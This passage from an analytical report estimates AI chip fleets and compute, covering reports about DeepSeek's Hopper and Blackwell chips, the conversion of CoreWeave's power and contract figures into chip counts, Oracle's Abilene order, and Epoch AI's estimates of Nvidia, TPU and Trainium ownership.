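The evidence is best for the oldest chips. The Financial Times reported that High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many. SemiAnalysis dates the purchase to 2021, before the first US export restrictions. DeepSeek described a cluster of 10,000 A100s, called Fire-Flyer 2, in a 2024 paper.

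In interviews from 2023, quoted by CSIS, Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, described going from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and said that High-Flyer had always tried to deploy as much computing power as possible. These remarks make a large purchase of H800s quite plausible. High-Flyer had the money, the data centers and a habit of buying early, and it could buy H800s legally for about a year. Ten thousand of them would have cost roughly $280 million, or about 3% of the more than $9 billion that Nvidia earned in China in that period.

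In July 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His statement could fit a lab with a few thousand Hoppers or one with 20,000 that wanted 100,000. Patel and colleagues mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs. Recruiters often exaggerate, but even if the claim was literally true, the A100s and 10,000 H800s would be enough to account for it.

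When DeepSeek's app became popular in early 2025, the company suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely. A shortage would suggest that the company didn't have a large reserve of idle chips, though a sudden rush of users could overwhelm a big fleet too.

The chips DeepSeek itself has described, 2,048 H800s and 10,000 A100s, equal about 5,200 H100 equivalents. All the chips in SemiAnalysis's breakdown equal about 27,700. This fivefold range is nearly useless to a competitor trying to plan against DeepSeek.

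### What DeepSeek's own statements are worth

The 10,000 H100s are the most contentious part of the estimate because DeepSeek could not have bought them legally. DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any H100s it had because, as Allen points out, admitting to training on them would mean confessing to activity that is illegal under US law.

This means DeepSeek's statements about H800s provide almost no evidence on whether it also had H100s. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that DeepSeek has a stock of H100s at 50%. DeepSeek would report using H800s whether or not it had H100s, so the report should neither raise nor lower the outsider's estimate.

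Allen's argument matters less for the size of the V3 run. An H800 and an H100 have the same 8-bit rating, so DeepSeek's compute in H100e would have been the same if it had secretly used H100s instead of H800s. DeepSeek did have a separate reason to understate its GPU-hours, to look efficient, but the rough checks above limit how far it could have gone. The incentive Allen describes could still have led DeepSeek to hide the rest of its chip stock.

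V3's design provides better evidence of the chip type. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Allen cites, noted that many of DeepSeek's techniques make most sense on chips with slow connections. For instance, DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers to reduce network traffic, and had to set aside 20 of each chip's processor cores to manage communication. A lab would be unlikely to do so much work just to support a cover story. Allen accepts this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, but it doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

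In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also said that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. The official gave no number, and "access" could include chips that DeepSeek rented abroad, which would count as compute it used but not compute it owned.

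### The *Nature* paper of September 2025

The first version of the R1 paper gave no figure for compute. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because a figure would show that the company had more GPUs than its public image suggested. DeepSeek published a small figure that September in the journal *Nature*.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the underlying model. The new figure did not support SemiAnalysis's interpretation of the earlier silence, though it was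 again DeepSeek's own account of selected runs.

DeepSeek also wrote that it had prepared for R1 by experimenting with a smaller model on A100s. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* presented this as the first acknowledgment that DeepSeek owned A100s, but the Fire-Flyer 2 paper had already disclosed them. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s had arrived before the export restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. That supports DeepSeek's account of how it got the H800s, though Nvidia had its own reasons to want the sale to look legal. Neither company disclosed how many chips DeepSeek had in total.

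### From Hopper to Blackwell

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the US also bars from China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the unnamed sources said that companies installed the chips in data centers in other countries, passed inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia* reported that Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched but said it followed up every tip.

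In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia, and that it would remove technical signs of this before releasing the model. The official wouldn't explain how the government knew, and again didn't say how many chips were involved.

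The first public technical evidence came that November from Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training begins, software fills a new model with random numbers, which depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of these numbers remain in the finished model. DePue searched for the hardware layouts that would reproduce the traces. For 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, his results matched the named hardware every time.

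DePue found that traces in DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, both released in April 2026, match Blackwell chips. If DeepSeek did try to remove the evidence, it missed these traces. The traces in V3 match Hopper chips, as DeepSeek's account implies, but H100s and H800s would leave the same traces, so the method can't settle the older dispute about H100s. It also can't show where the Blackwells were or whether DeepSeek broke any law to use them.

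DePue also used V4-Pro's size and training data to estimate that training it took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. The V4-Pro estimate assumes that DeepSeek trained the model on the same kind of chip that generated its first random numbers, which is likely but not certain. If so, the central estimate equals about 5,100 to 6,300 H100e, at least twice V3's cluster. This covers only the chips used for one training run. As of late 2026, no one, including DeepSeek, has published a confirmed count of the company's Hoppers or Blackwells.

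## Converting power figures and cloud contracts into chips, 2025

CoreWeave is much easier to study than DeepSeek. In March 2025 it filed a prospectus, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers. CoreWeave also disclosed its electrical power capacity for these GPUs, so analysts can calculate the power per GPU and apply it to companies that publish only their power capacity. Its later reports give its revenue and how much of it comes from its largest customers, which helps test methods for converting the value of a cloud contract into a number of chips.

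### Watts per GPU

Epoch AI starts from these year-end figures in the prospectus.

| End of | GPUs | Power | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

The average rose because CoreWeave's early fleet was a mixture of A100s and smaller GPUs, while from 2023 it mostly bought H100s, which need far more power. To get a figure for Hopper chips alone, Epoch AI uses only what CoreWeave added during 2024, which was 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW:

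290 million W ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 W per GPU.

An H100 by itself draws up to 700 W, a little under half of CoreWeave's figure per GPU. The rest powers the processors, memory and fans in its server and the networking equipment that connects the servers. Server specifications list a maximum draw of 10,200 W for an eight-GPU server, or 1,275 W per GPU. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment to get 1,454 W, about 1% less than CoreWeave's figure.

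An agreement this close is partly luck. Epoch AI's range for the extra equipment is 0 to 35%, so any figure from 1,275 to about 1,720 W per GPU would have been consistent with the specifications. CoreWeave's figures are also rounded. If each power total could be off by 5 MW, the company added between 280 and 300 MW, or 1,420 to 1,520 W per GPU. CoreWeave also testified to a US Senate committee that it had "more than 250,000" GPUs, and a higher count would mean fewer watts for each.

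The calculation assumes that nearly all the new GPUs were Hoppers. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1* reported that most of the fleet was Hoppers, and The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* noted that it also included some GB200s. Even if 5% of the new GPUs had been GB200s, the expected power would have risen only from 1,454 W to about 1,490 W.

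It matters more whether the 360 MW is IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assumes IT power, which companies that rent out computing equipment usually quote, and the power per GPU supports this. If CoreWeave had meant facility power, each GPU would have had only about 1,130 W of IT power at a PUE of 1.3, less than its share of the server's maximum draw. This isn't conclusive, since servers seldom run at their maximum and an operator might plan for less.

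The same subtraction for 2023 gives 1,667 W per added GPU, which is too high for H100s. Epoch AI explains the difference by assuming that CoreWeave retired half its older GPUs that year, freeing 5 MW. The new chips would then have had 65 MW, enough for 44,200 H100s. Adding the remaining older GPUs brings the total to within a few hundred of the 53,000 that CoreWeave disclosed.

### CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025

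During 2025 CoreWeave published its power capacity every quarter but not its GPU count. Capacity grew from 360 MW to 420, 470, 590 and then 850 MW. The compute added by the extra 490 MW depends on the chips, since a megawatt of H100s provides about 680 H100e and a megawatt of GB200s about 1,210. CoreWeave would have ended the year with about 580,000 H100e if it had added only H100s, or about 840,000 if it had added only GB200s.

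Epoch AI chooses a value in this range by assuming that CoreWeave bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It also allows for a deployment lag of one quarter in the first half of the year, falling to about five weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI shortened the lag partly because CoreWeave said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a building, and partly because idle chips are expensive. The 260 MW that CoreWeave added in the last quarter would power about 120,000 Blackwells, worth roughly $4 billion.

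On these assumptions CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs in 2025, and Blackwells took around four-fifths of the new power. The fleet reached 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

That interval of about 3% either way is too narrow. It accounts for uncertainty about Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power each Blackwell needs, but not for the chance that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips from other buyers. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes the company as early to deploy both the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, so Blackwells may well have made up an above-average share of its purchases.

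One of Epoch AI's own checks falls outside the interval. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus in Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI, had 510,000 H100e on 590 MW of IT power in March 2026. At that ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI considers this close enough. But Abilene's chips are Blackwells, so it should have much more compute per megawatt than CoreWeave, where about half the power still went to Hoppers. Some of Abilene's power may have been ready before its chips were. If that was also true of CoreWeave, the estimate of 781,000 is too high.

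CoreWeave probably also owned chips it had not yet installed, which Epoch AI estimates brought its total to 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI describes these extra chips as 79,000 GPUs, but they would have needed only about 70 MW, enough for roughly 32,000 Blackwells. That many Blackwells would equal about 80,000 H100e, so the 79,000 was probably a count of H100e rather than GPUs.

### Checking the fleet against revenue

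CoreWeave makes nearly all its money by renting out GPUs, so its revenue provides another check on the estimate of its fleet. Epoch AI assumed that Hoppers rented for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, that customers paid for 80% of the available hours, and that new chips came into service steadily through each quarter. On those assumptions, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, with a 90% interval of $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

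This makes a large error in the fleet less likely, but the check tests only the product of chips, price and hours sold. A fleet 20% smaller would have earned the same revenue at prices 25% higher. The assumption that 80% of hours were sold also looks low for a company with mostly long-term customers. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 attributes 98% of revenue to customer commitments, and customers with such contracts usually pay whether or not they use the chips. If customers had paid for 95% of the hours, the same fleet and prices would have produced $5.85 billion, about 15% more than CoreWeave earned.

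The fit is worse in the following months. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.5 GW of active power in mid-2026, which would mean a little over 1.5 million H100e if the additions were all Blackwells. With Epoch AI's prices, its 80% figure and steady growth, CoreWeave should have earned roughly $5.5 billion in the first half of the year, but it earned about $4.7 billion. This is most likely because much of the new power arrived late in the half-year and some of it had no working chips yet. Power is therefore a better guide to a fleet that is growing slowly than to one that nearly doubles in six months.

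### From yearly spending to chips

When outsiders know a lab's cloud bill or contract, the conversion is

H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760).

Rental prices are usually per GPU-hour, so they first need converting to prices per H100-equivalent (H100e) hour. A GB200 that rents for $3.30 an hour counts as 2.53 H100e, so it costs about $1.30 per H100e-hour.

The most recent detailed prices come from SemiAnalysis surveys in August 2025, and Epoch AI uses them for long contracts. An H100 cost $1.30 an hour, an H200 $1.60, a GB200 $3.30 and a GB300 $3.96. Compute therefore cost about the same on the new chips as on the old ones, between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour. Someone who knows what a lab spent under contracts like these can estimate its compute without knowing exactly which chips it rented.

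Prices have probably risen since then. CoreWeave's managers said in the *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that average prices for A100s, H100s, H200s and L40s had all increased from the previous quarter. Three months later, in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), they said they expected margins on new contracts to be 5 to 10 percentage points higher than on other recent contracts. This also suggests that prices rose, though lower costs could explain the higher margins too.

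One deal suggests a far larger increase. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Google may be paying extra to get capacity quickly, or for more than the chips, so the price may not be typical. Still, converting the payment at $1.30 per H100e-hour would give about 970,000 H100e, more than three times as many as Google rented.

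The table gives the compute that $1 billion a year buys at different prices. To convert another amount, multiply by the number of billions.

| Price per H100e-hour | Where the price comes from | H100e for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | H100 or GB200, August 2025 | 88,000 |
| $1.60 | H200, August 2025 | 71,000 |
| $2.00 | Epoch AI's assumption for CoreWeave's Hoppers | 57,000 |
| $3.00 | One-year H100 rental, 2023 | 38,000 |
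| $4.50 | Google's deal with SpaceX | 25,000 |
| $6.16 | CoreWeave's list price for H100s, early 2025 | 19,000 |

List prices are the worst choice for converting a cloud contract into chips. The Next Platform calculated that CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs would bring in $13.49 billion a year if it rented out every hour at its list price of $49.24 for eight H100s. Its revenue in 2024 was $1.92 billion, partly because its fleet was smaller for most of that year. But at the list price, $1.92 billion would have rented only about 36,000 GPUs for the full year, whereas CoreWeave had around 150,000 on average if it added them steadily.

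The right price is an average over the contracts a lab is currently paying for, some of which may be years old. Today's market price is useful mainly for new contracts. CoreWeave's average contract length rose from four years to five during 2025. A lab that signed most of its contracts in 2023 could still be paying 2023 prices, and one that signed in late 2025 would be protected from later price increases.

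A year's spending also gives only the average compute during that year. If a lab's spending triples at a steady rate from January to December and prices don't change, its compute at the end of the year is about 1.65 times the average. Epoch AI makes this kind of adjustment when it uses cloud bills to estimate the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cash payments can be misleading too, since customers often pay before the chips are running. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion in deferred revenue, which is money it had billed or received for services it had yet to provide. Its revenue for the quarter was $2.08 billion. These advances may grow. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that prepayments from customers and money from hardware partners such as Nvidia would cover most of the company's capital needs in 2027 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide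 after posting a strong earnings beat*).

### What a gigawatt costs

Combining the power and price conversions gives an estimate of what a gigawatt costs to rent. One gigawatt of IT power can run about 478,000 GB200s, which cost $13.8 billion a year at $3.30 an hour each. If the gigawatt is facility power and the PUE is 1.3, it can run only 368,000 GB200s, which cost $10.6 billion a year. Over five years, the rent comes to $53 billion to $69 billion.

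The dollar figure reported for a gigawatt depends on what it covers. Rough estimates from late 2025 put the buildings, power supply and cooling at $10 billion to $15 billion and the computing hardware, including networking and installation, at another $30 billion to $35 billion. News reports could describe the same gigawatt of facility power as a $10 billion construction project, a $30 billion hardware order, a $45 billion data center or a $60 billion cloud contract. An estimator would overestimate the capacity by treating the $60 billion as the cost of construction, which implies more than one gigawatt, or as a single year's rent, which implies five or six.

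### Meta's cloud contracts

Few reports make clear how a contract's value is spread over time. In late September 2025, Meta agreed to buy up to $14.2 billion of computing capacity from CoreWeave. Crouse (2025), in *Meta Inks $14.2B AI Infrastructure Deal With CoreWeave*, reported that the deal runs through December 2031, gives Meta access to GB300s and has an option for expansion in 2032. The contract lasts more than six years, so it averages about $2.3 billion a year, enough to rent some 66,000 GB300s, or 168,000 H100e. Dividing the full $14.2 billion by the cost of renting a GB300 for one year would wrongly give about 410,000 chips.

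Even the smaller figure is a poor guide to how many chips Meta had at first, because CoreWeave has to find a building, get power and install the hardware before Meta can use it. Intrator said the capacity would come online in 2026. CoreWeave's 10-Q for the first quarter of that year gives an upper limit on how much was running. It reported $2,078 million in revenue, and only its top two customers, called A and B, each supplied 10% or more of it. If Meta was neither of them, it spent less than $208 million that quarter, or $831 million at a yearly rate. That is 36% of $2.3 billion, so Meta was using at most about a third of the average capacity, or about 24,000 GB300s.

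The limit depends on Epoch AI being right that A and B are Microsoft and OpenAI. Customer A supplied 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and Microsoft is known to have been CoreWeave's dominant customer, with 62% of revenue in 2024 and 71% in the second quarter of 2025. OpenAI is an obvious candidate for B because it has large contracts with CoreWeave, but the case is a bit weaker. If B, which supplied 20% of revenue, was Meta instead, Meta was spending $1.66 billion a year, or about 72% of the contract's average rate.

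Another detail in the same filing fits Epoch AI's interpretation. At the end of March, an unnamed Customer C owed CoreWeave about $466 million, 22% of what all customers owed it, but had supplied less than $208 million of the quarter's revenue. CoreWeave seems to have billed this customer well before delivering most of the service, as it might with a large new contract. Customer C could be Meta, but nothing in the filing confirms it.

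The limit also covers everything Meta bought from CoreWeave, including services under older contracts, so the new deal's share must have been smaller. But the limit is a three-month average, so Meta could have ended the quarter above it if CoreWeave switched on a large block of chips in March.

If Customer B is OpenAI, then OpenAI was spending $1.66 billion a year with CoreWeave in early 2026. Its $22 billion in contracts would average $4.4 billion a year over five years, so it too was spending at less than 40% of the full rate.

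Meta signed other cloud deals in 2025, worth $10 billion over six years with Google and $3 billion over five years with Nebius, another neocloud. It also reportedly agreed to a $20 billion deal with Oracle, but neither company has confirmed it and its length is unknown. The four contracts average nearly $8 billion a year if the Oracle deal lasts six years, or about $11 billion if it lasts three. Epoch AI's central estimate of Meta's actual cloud spending at the end of 2025 is $1.06 billion a year, with an interval from zero to $3.26 billion. That would pay for about 91,000 H100e. Using $8 billion instead would have given a number more than seven times as high.

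Contracts can also change after they are announced. A filing from April 2026, republished by Boardroom Alpha, records a new Meta order with CoreWeave that runs until December 2032. Meta had also used an existing option to get more capacity until April 2032. Such options don't count toward the original contract value, so a buyer can add chips without a new deal, and analysts won't know until the seller discloses it. Under the terms in the filing, either side can terminate "for cause", which normally means a serious failure by the other party. Meta therefore can't end the contract just because it needs less compute, though a long delay by CoreWeave might give it grounds to.

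Delays are common enough to affect the totals. CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast in November 2025 because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data center (SiliconANGLE, *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast*, 2025). Some of its contracts start on a fixed date, but others start only when it delivers the chips. CoreWeave (2026) says in its results for the second quarter of 2026 that its whole backlog is conditional on delivering the service and keeping it available. The company also has the right to resell some of the capacity that customers have committed to buy, in which case someone else would be using those chips.

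At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $98.8 billion of unfulfilled contracts in total. Spread evenly over five years, this would be almost $20 billion a year, 2.4 times CoreWeave's annual revenue rate at the time. CoreWeave expected to recognize 36% of the total in the first two years, 39% in the next two and 25% in the three years after that. An estimate based on the even spread would therefore have been much too high for early 2026, but might be about right for 2028.

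Contracted power is misleading for the same reason. CoreWeave told the Senate in 2025 that it had contracts for 1.3 GW, although it had ended 2024 with only 360 MW in use. By mid-2026 it had contracts for about 3.7 GW and was using a little over 1.5 GW. Estimators should check that a company's power figure is labeled "active" before converting it into chips.

### Oracle's $40 billion order for Abilene

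When a report gives both a total price and a number of chips, dividing the price by the number of chips may reveal a mistake. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for the Abilene campus, or $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI puts the usual price below $50,000, even including the rest of the server rack and its networking, so the order should have cost at most about $20 billion. Google had reportedly ordered the same number of GB200s in 2024 for about $15 billion.

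The two figures therefore give estimates of Abilene's compute that differ by a factor of two. At $50,000 per chip, $40 billion would buy 800,000 GB200s, or about 2 million H100e, while the reported 400,000 chips equal about 1 million H100e. Power can help decide between them. The 400,000 chips need about 840 MW of IT power, or roughly 1.1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3. The site would need more than 2 GW of facility power for 800,000 chips.

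Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion might include a later expansion or the cost of other equipment. The second explanation fits the cost per gigawatt given above, since $40 billion is close to the price of a complete site with 400,000 GB200s. But Oracle leases its data centers and doesn't usually pay for the buildings up front. Abilene belongs at least partly to the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl. If the figure includes construction, the report probably combined several companies' spending and attributed all of it to Oracle.

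Oracle's accounts also make it unlikely that it spent $40 billion on Abilene's chips in 2025. Its capex for all sites and customers was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year, and that Abilene had about 250,000 H100e, or 100,000 Blackwells, by September. Oracle could plausibly have sent half its new chips there, because OpenAI is its largest cloud customer.

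Even the more believable half of the report described a plan. By March 2026 Abilene had about 510,000 H100e, or roughly 200,000 GB200s, and in April Oracle had still not completed the phase meant to hold 400,000 GB200s. Someone who counted the whole order as running in September 2025 would have overestimated the site's compute by a factor of four, even with the right number for the size of the order.

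## A worldwide count of who owns AI chips, early 2026

Estimates of individual companies' fleets can each look reasonable and still add up to more chips than exist. A worldwide count helps prevent this because a chip assigned to Oracle can't also be assigned to Microsoft or Meta. Epoch AI published such a count in two parts. The first, Chip Sales, estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied. It was released on January 8, 2026, and put the total at over 15 million H100e, which need more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The second, Chip Owners, followed in April and divides those chips among the companies that own them.

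Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts chips without an identified owner in a category called "Other", so the owners' totals should match the world total even if the estimates for Microsoft and Meta are both wrong. Nvidia's statements about its customers and the capex those customers report are better tests of the estimates.

### Fitting the shares to Nvidia's disclosures and capex

The count started from the 2024 shares described earlier. Analysts had published no comparable breakdown for 2025. Nvidia sold almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so a slightly outdated share could now produce a large error.

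Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data center revenue to large cloud providers in the quarter to July 2025, and just under 50% in the quarter before. The 2024 shares of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle total only 42%, so at least one of those shares must have grown. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Chip Owners raises Oracle's share from about 5% to 7 or 8% and Amazon's and Google's from 8% to about 9% each, and leaves Microsoft's at 21%. These rounded shares total 46 or 47%, still slightly below Nvidia's figures.

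The second constraint is capex. Microsoft spent about $110 billion in 2025, Meta $72 billion and Oracle about $35 billion, a ratio of roughly 3 to 2 to 1. Epoch AI keeps its estimates of their Nvidia purchases close to that ratio, with a little extra for Oracle because most of its capex goes to computing equipment.

Google's capex is harder to use. It was about $18 billion higher than Meta's, but Google probably spent more than that on data centers for its own TPUs. This is consistent with Google buying fewer Nvidia chips than Meta, but it doesn't show how many fewer. Epoch AI thinks Google's and Amazon's shares were each unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 15%.

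Meta's share shows how the capex check works. In fiscal 2025 Nvidia's data center revenue was $115.2 billion, and Meta's 11% share of that is $12.7 billion, or 32% of Meta's 2024 capex of about $39 billion. A year later Nvidia's data center revenue was about $194 billion. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, it would have paid Nvidia $21.3 billion, or 30% of its $72 billion capex.

That would mean the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia fell in a year when Meta's spending nearly doubled, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. At that share, Meta would have paid Nvidia $25.2 billion, or 35% of its capex, and the fraction would have kept rising.

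The evidence for this change is fairly weak. The fall was less than three percentage points, and Meta could have spent the difference on buildings, power equipment or other companies' chips. Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex, which put Meta at about 11% and Microsoft at about 18%. For Meta, the two-point increase adds roughly 180,000 H100e in 2025, about a tenth of its Nvidia compute at the end of that year.

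A change in Nvidia's wording could also mislead anyone repeating this estimate. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% of data center revenue to "hyperscalers", which its finance chief said meant the top five customers. The earlier 50% had covered large cloud providers, which don't include Meta. Almost the same percentage now covers a group that does include Meta, which implies that the five companies' combined share fell by several points. Epoch AI reduced all five shares for that quarter to total 53%, which puts Meta back below 12%.

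### Counting Google's TPUs

Google kept all its TPUs until 2026, so they had no market price and no customer list. But Google pays Broadcom for them, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Chip Sales starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Around 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom processors such as TPUs, and the rest came from networking chips. If Google accounted for 90% of the custom-processor revenue, it spent about $12 billion.

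The figure for 2024 is firmer because Meta had to report what it paid Broadcom, whose chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Meta paid about $987 million. Subtracting this from Broadcom's $8 billion to $8.5 billion in custom processor revenue leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's total capex grew by roughly 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion that year.

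To turn this spending into chips, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make, adding up the processor, memory, packaging and assembly. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

The TPU v6e, the main model of 2025, costs Broadcom about $1,750 to make. Epoch AI puts the gross margin at 50 to 65%, and the midpoint of 57.5% gives a price of about $4,100. The same formula gives about $12,000 for the newer v7. One research firm put the v7 at $8,000, and at that price the same money would have bought 50% more chips.

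The chip model matters even more than the price. A v6e counts as 0.93 H100e, and the older v5e, at $2,700, as only 0.20. A million dollars buys about 226 H100e of v6e chips but only 74 H100e of v5e chips. Google doesn't publish its production mix, so Epoch AI relies on product announcements and conversations with experts to estimate it.

The results are sensitive to this mix. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its model to assume a faster switch from each TPU generation to the next, according to its *Changelog* for Chip Sales. The revision raised the number of TPUs by only 5% but their compute by 36%. In the revised table, Google received about 2.2 million TPUs in 2024 and 2.4 million in the first ten months of 2025, but the compute added tripled from about 0.7 million H100e to 2.2 million.

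### TPUs in 2026

The calculation became harder in 2026 because Broadcom's revenue no longer came almost entirely from Google. Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU v7 chips for itself. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic was buying over 400,000 of the million or more TPUs it committed to in 2025 and renting over 600,000 through Google's cloud.

Dividing Anthropic's $21 billion order by $12,000 per chip gives 1.75 million chips, which is probably too high a count for 2026. Tan described that year's deliveries as one gigawatt, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 v7 chips. The order probably included complete racks and networking, and some of it may be for delivery after 2026.

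*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) gives the latest estimate, roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second. It estimates their total compute at 2 million H100e, twice the second-quarter figure. That is about half the compute of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025. The average chip had 2.5 H100e of compute, slightly more than a v7, so the shipments presumably included some newer models. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had begun shipping one, the TPU 8i.

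Broadcom's revenue offers a rough check. TIKR's *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028* gives $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the fiscal quarter that ended in July, apparently the one Somala and You used. If custom processors still made up 65 to 70% of this, they brought in $10.9 billion to $11.7 billion. At the v7's price, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion, leaving $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion for the chips Broadcom was also making for OpenAI and Meta. The split looks plausible, but the newer TPUs may cost more than the v7, and attributing more of the revenue to OpenAI's chips would lower the TPU count.

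Broadcom's accounts may also miss some TPUs. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, the chip company MediaTek designs several models for Google, including the 8i. This conflicts with Tan's statement that Broadcom was shipping the 8i, though the two companies may each do part of the work. The Next Web also reported that Google projected 4.3 million TPU shipments in 2026.

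Broadcom alone seems unlikely to reach that number. It forecast $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its next quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. If TPU shipments grow in proportion, they will be a little over 1 million that quarter. Even if the first quarter was as large as the second, the total for four quarters would be about 2.8 million. Either MediaTek would have to supply the other 1.5 million, or the projection was too high.

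### Amazon's Trainium chips

Amazon designs its Trainium chips in-house and doesn't report what it spends on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* called its Trainium estimates its least certain. In the January table, Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips for 2024 and 2025 and gave no interval, but noted that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million.

On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". The January estimate was almost 80% too high.

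The estimate relied on Project Rainier, the data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and that the site in Madison, Mississippi, had about 320,000. It then had to allow for chips elsewhere. It assumed that Rainier had 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all those that Amazon had. Using the midpoint of each range gives

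1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.8 million.

The full simulation of these assumptions has a median of 1.9 million chips and a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval. If the two sites had 1.03 million chips, they had 74% of all Trainium2 chips, close to the model's maximum of 77%. Either Amazon had sent very few chips anywhere else, or the site estimates were too high.

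A forecast based on chip manufacturing was much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to package about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2024 was a quarter as large, which brings the two-year total to almost 1.4 million. The forecast was available a year before Amazon's announcement, though a single accurate forecast could be luck.

Amazon's figure is also open to interpretation. The company said on its earnings call that it had "landed" over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which could mean they were delivered or running. The call took place five weeks after the end of the year, so the figure may differ from the year-end total. Epoch AI has based its Trainium2 estimate on this figure since March 2026, allowing for an error of about 10%, so the estimate can no longer be used to test Epoch AI's methods.

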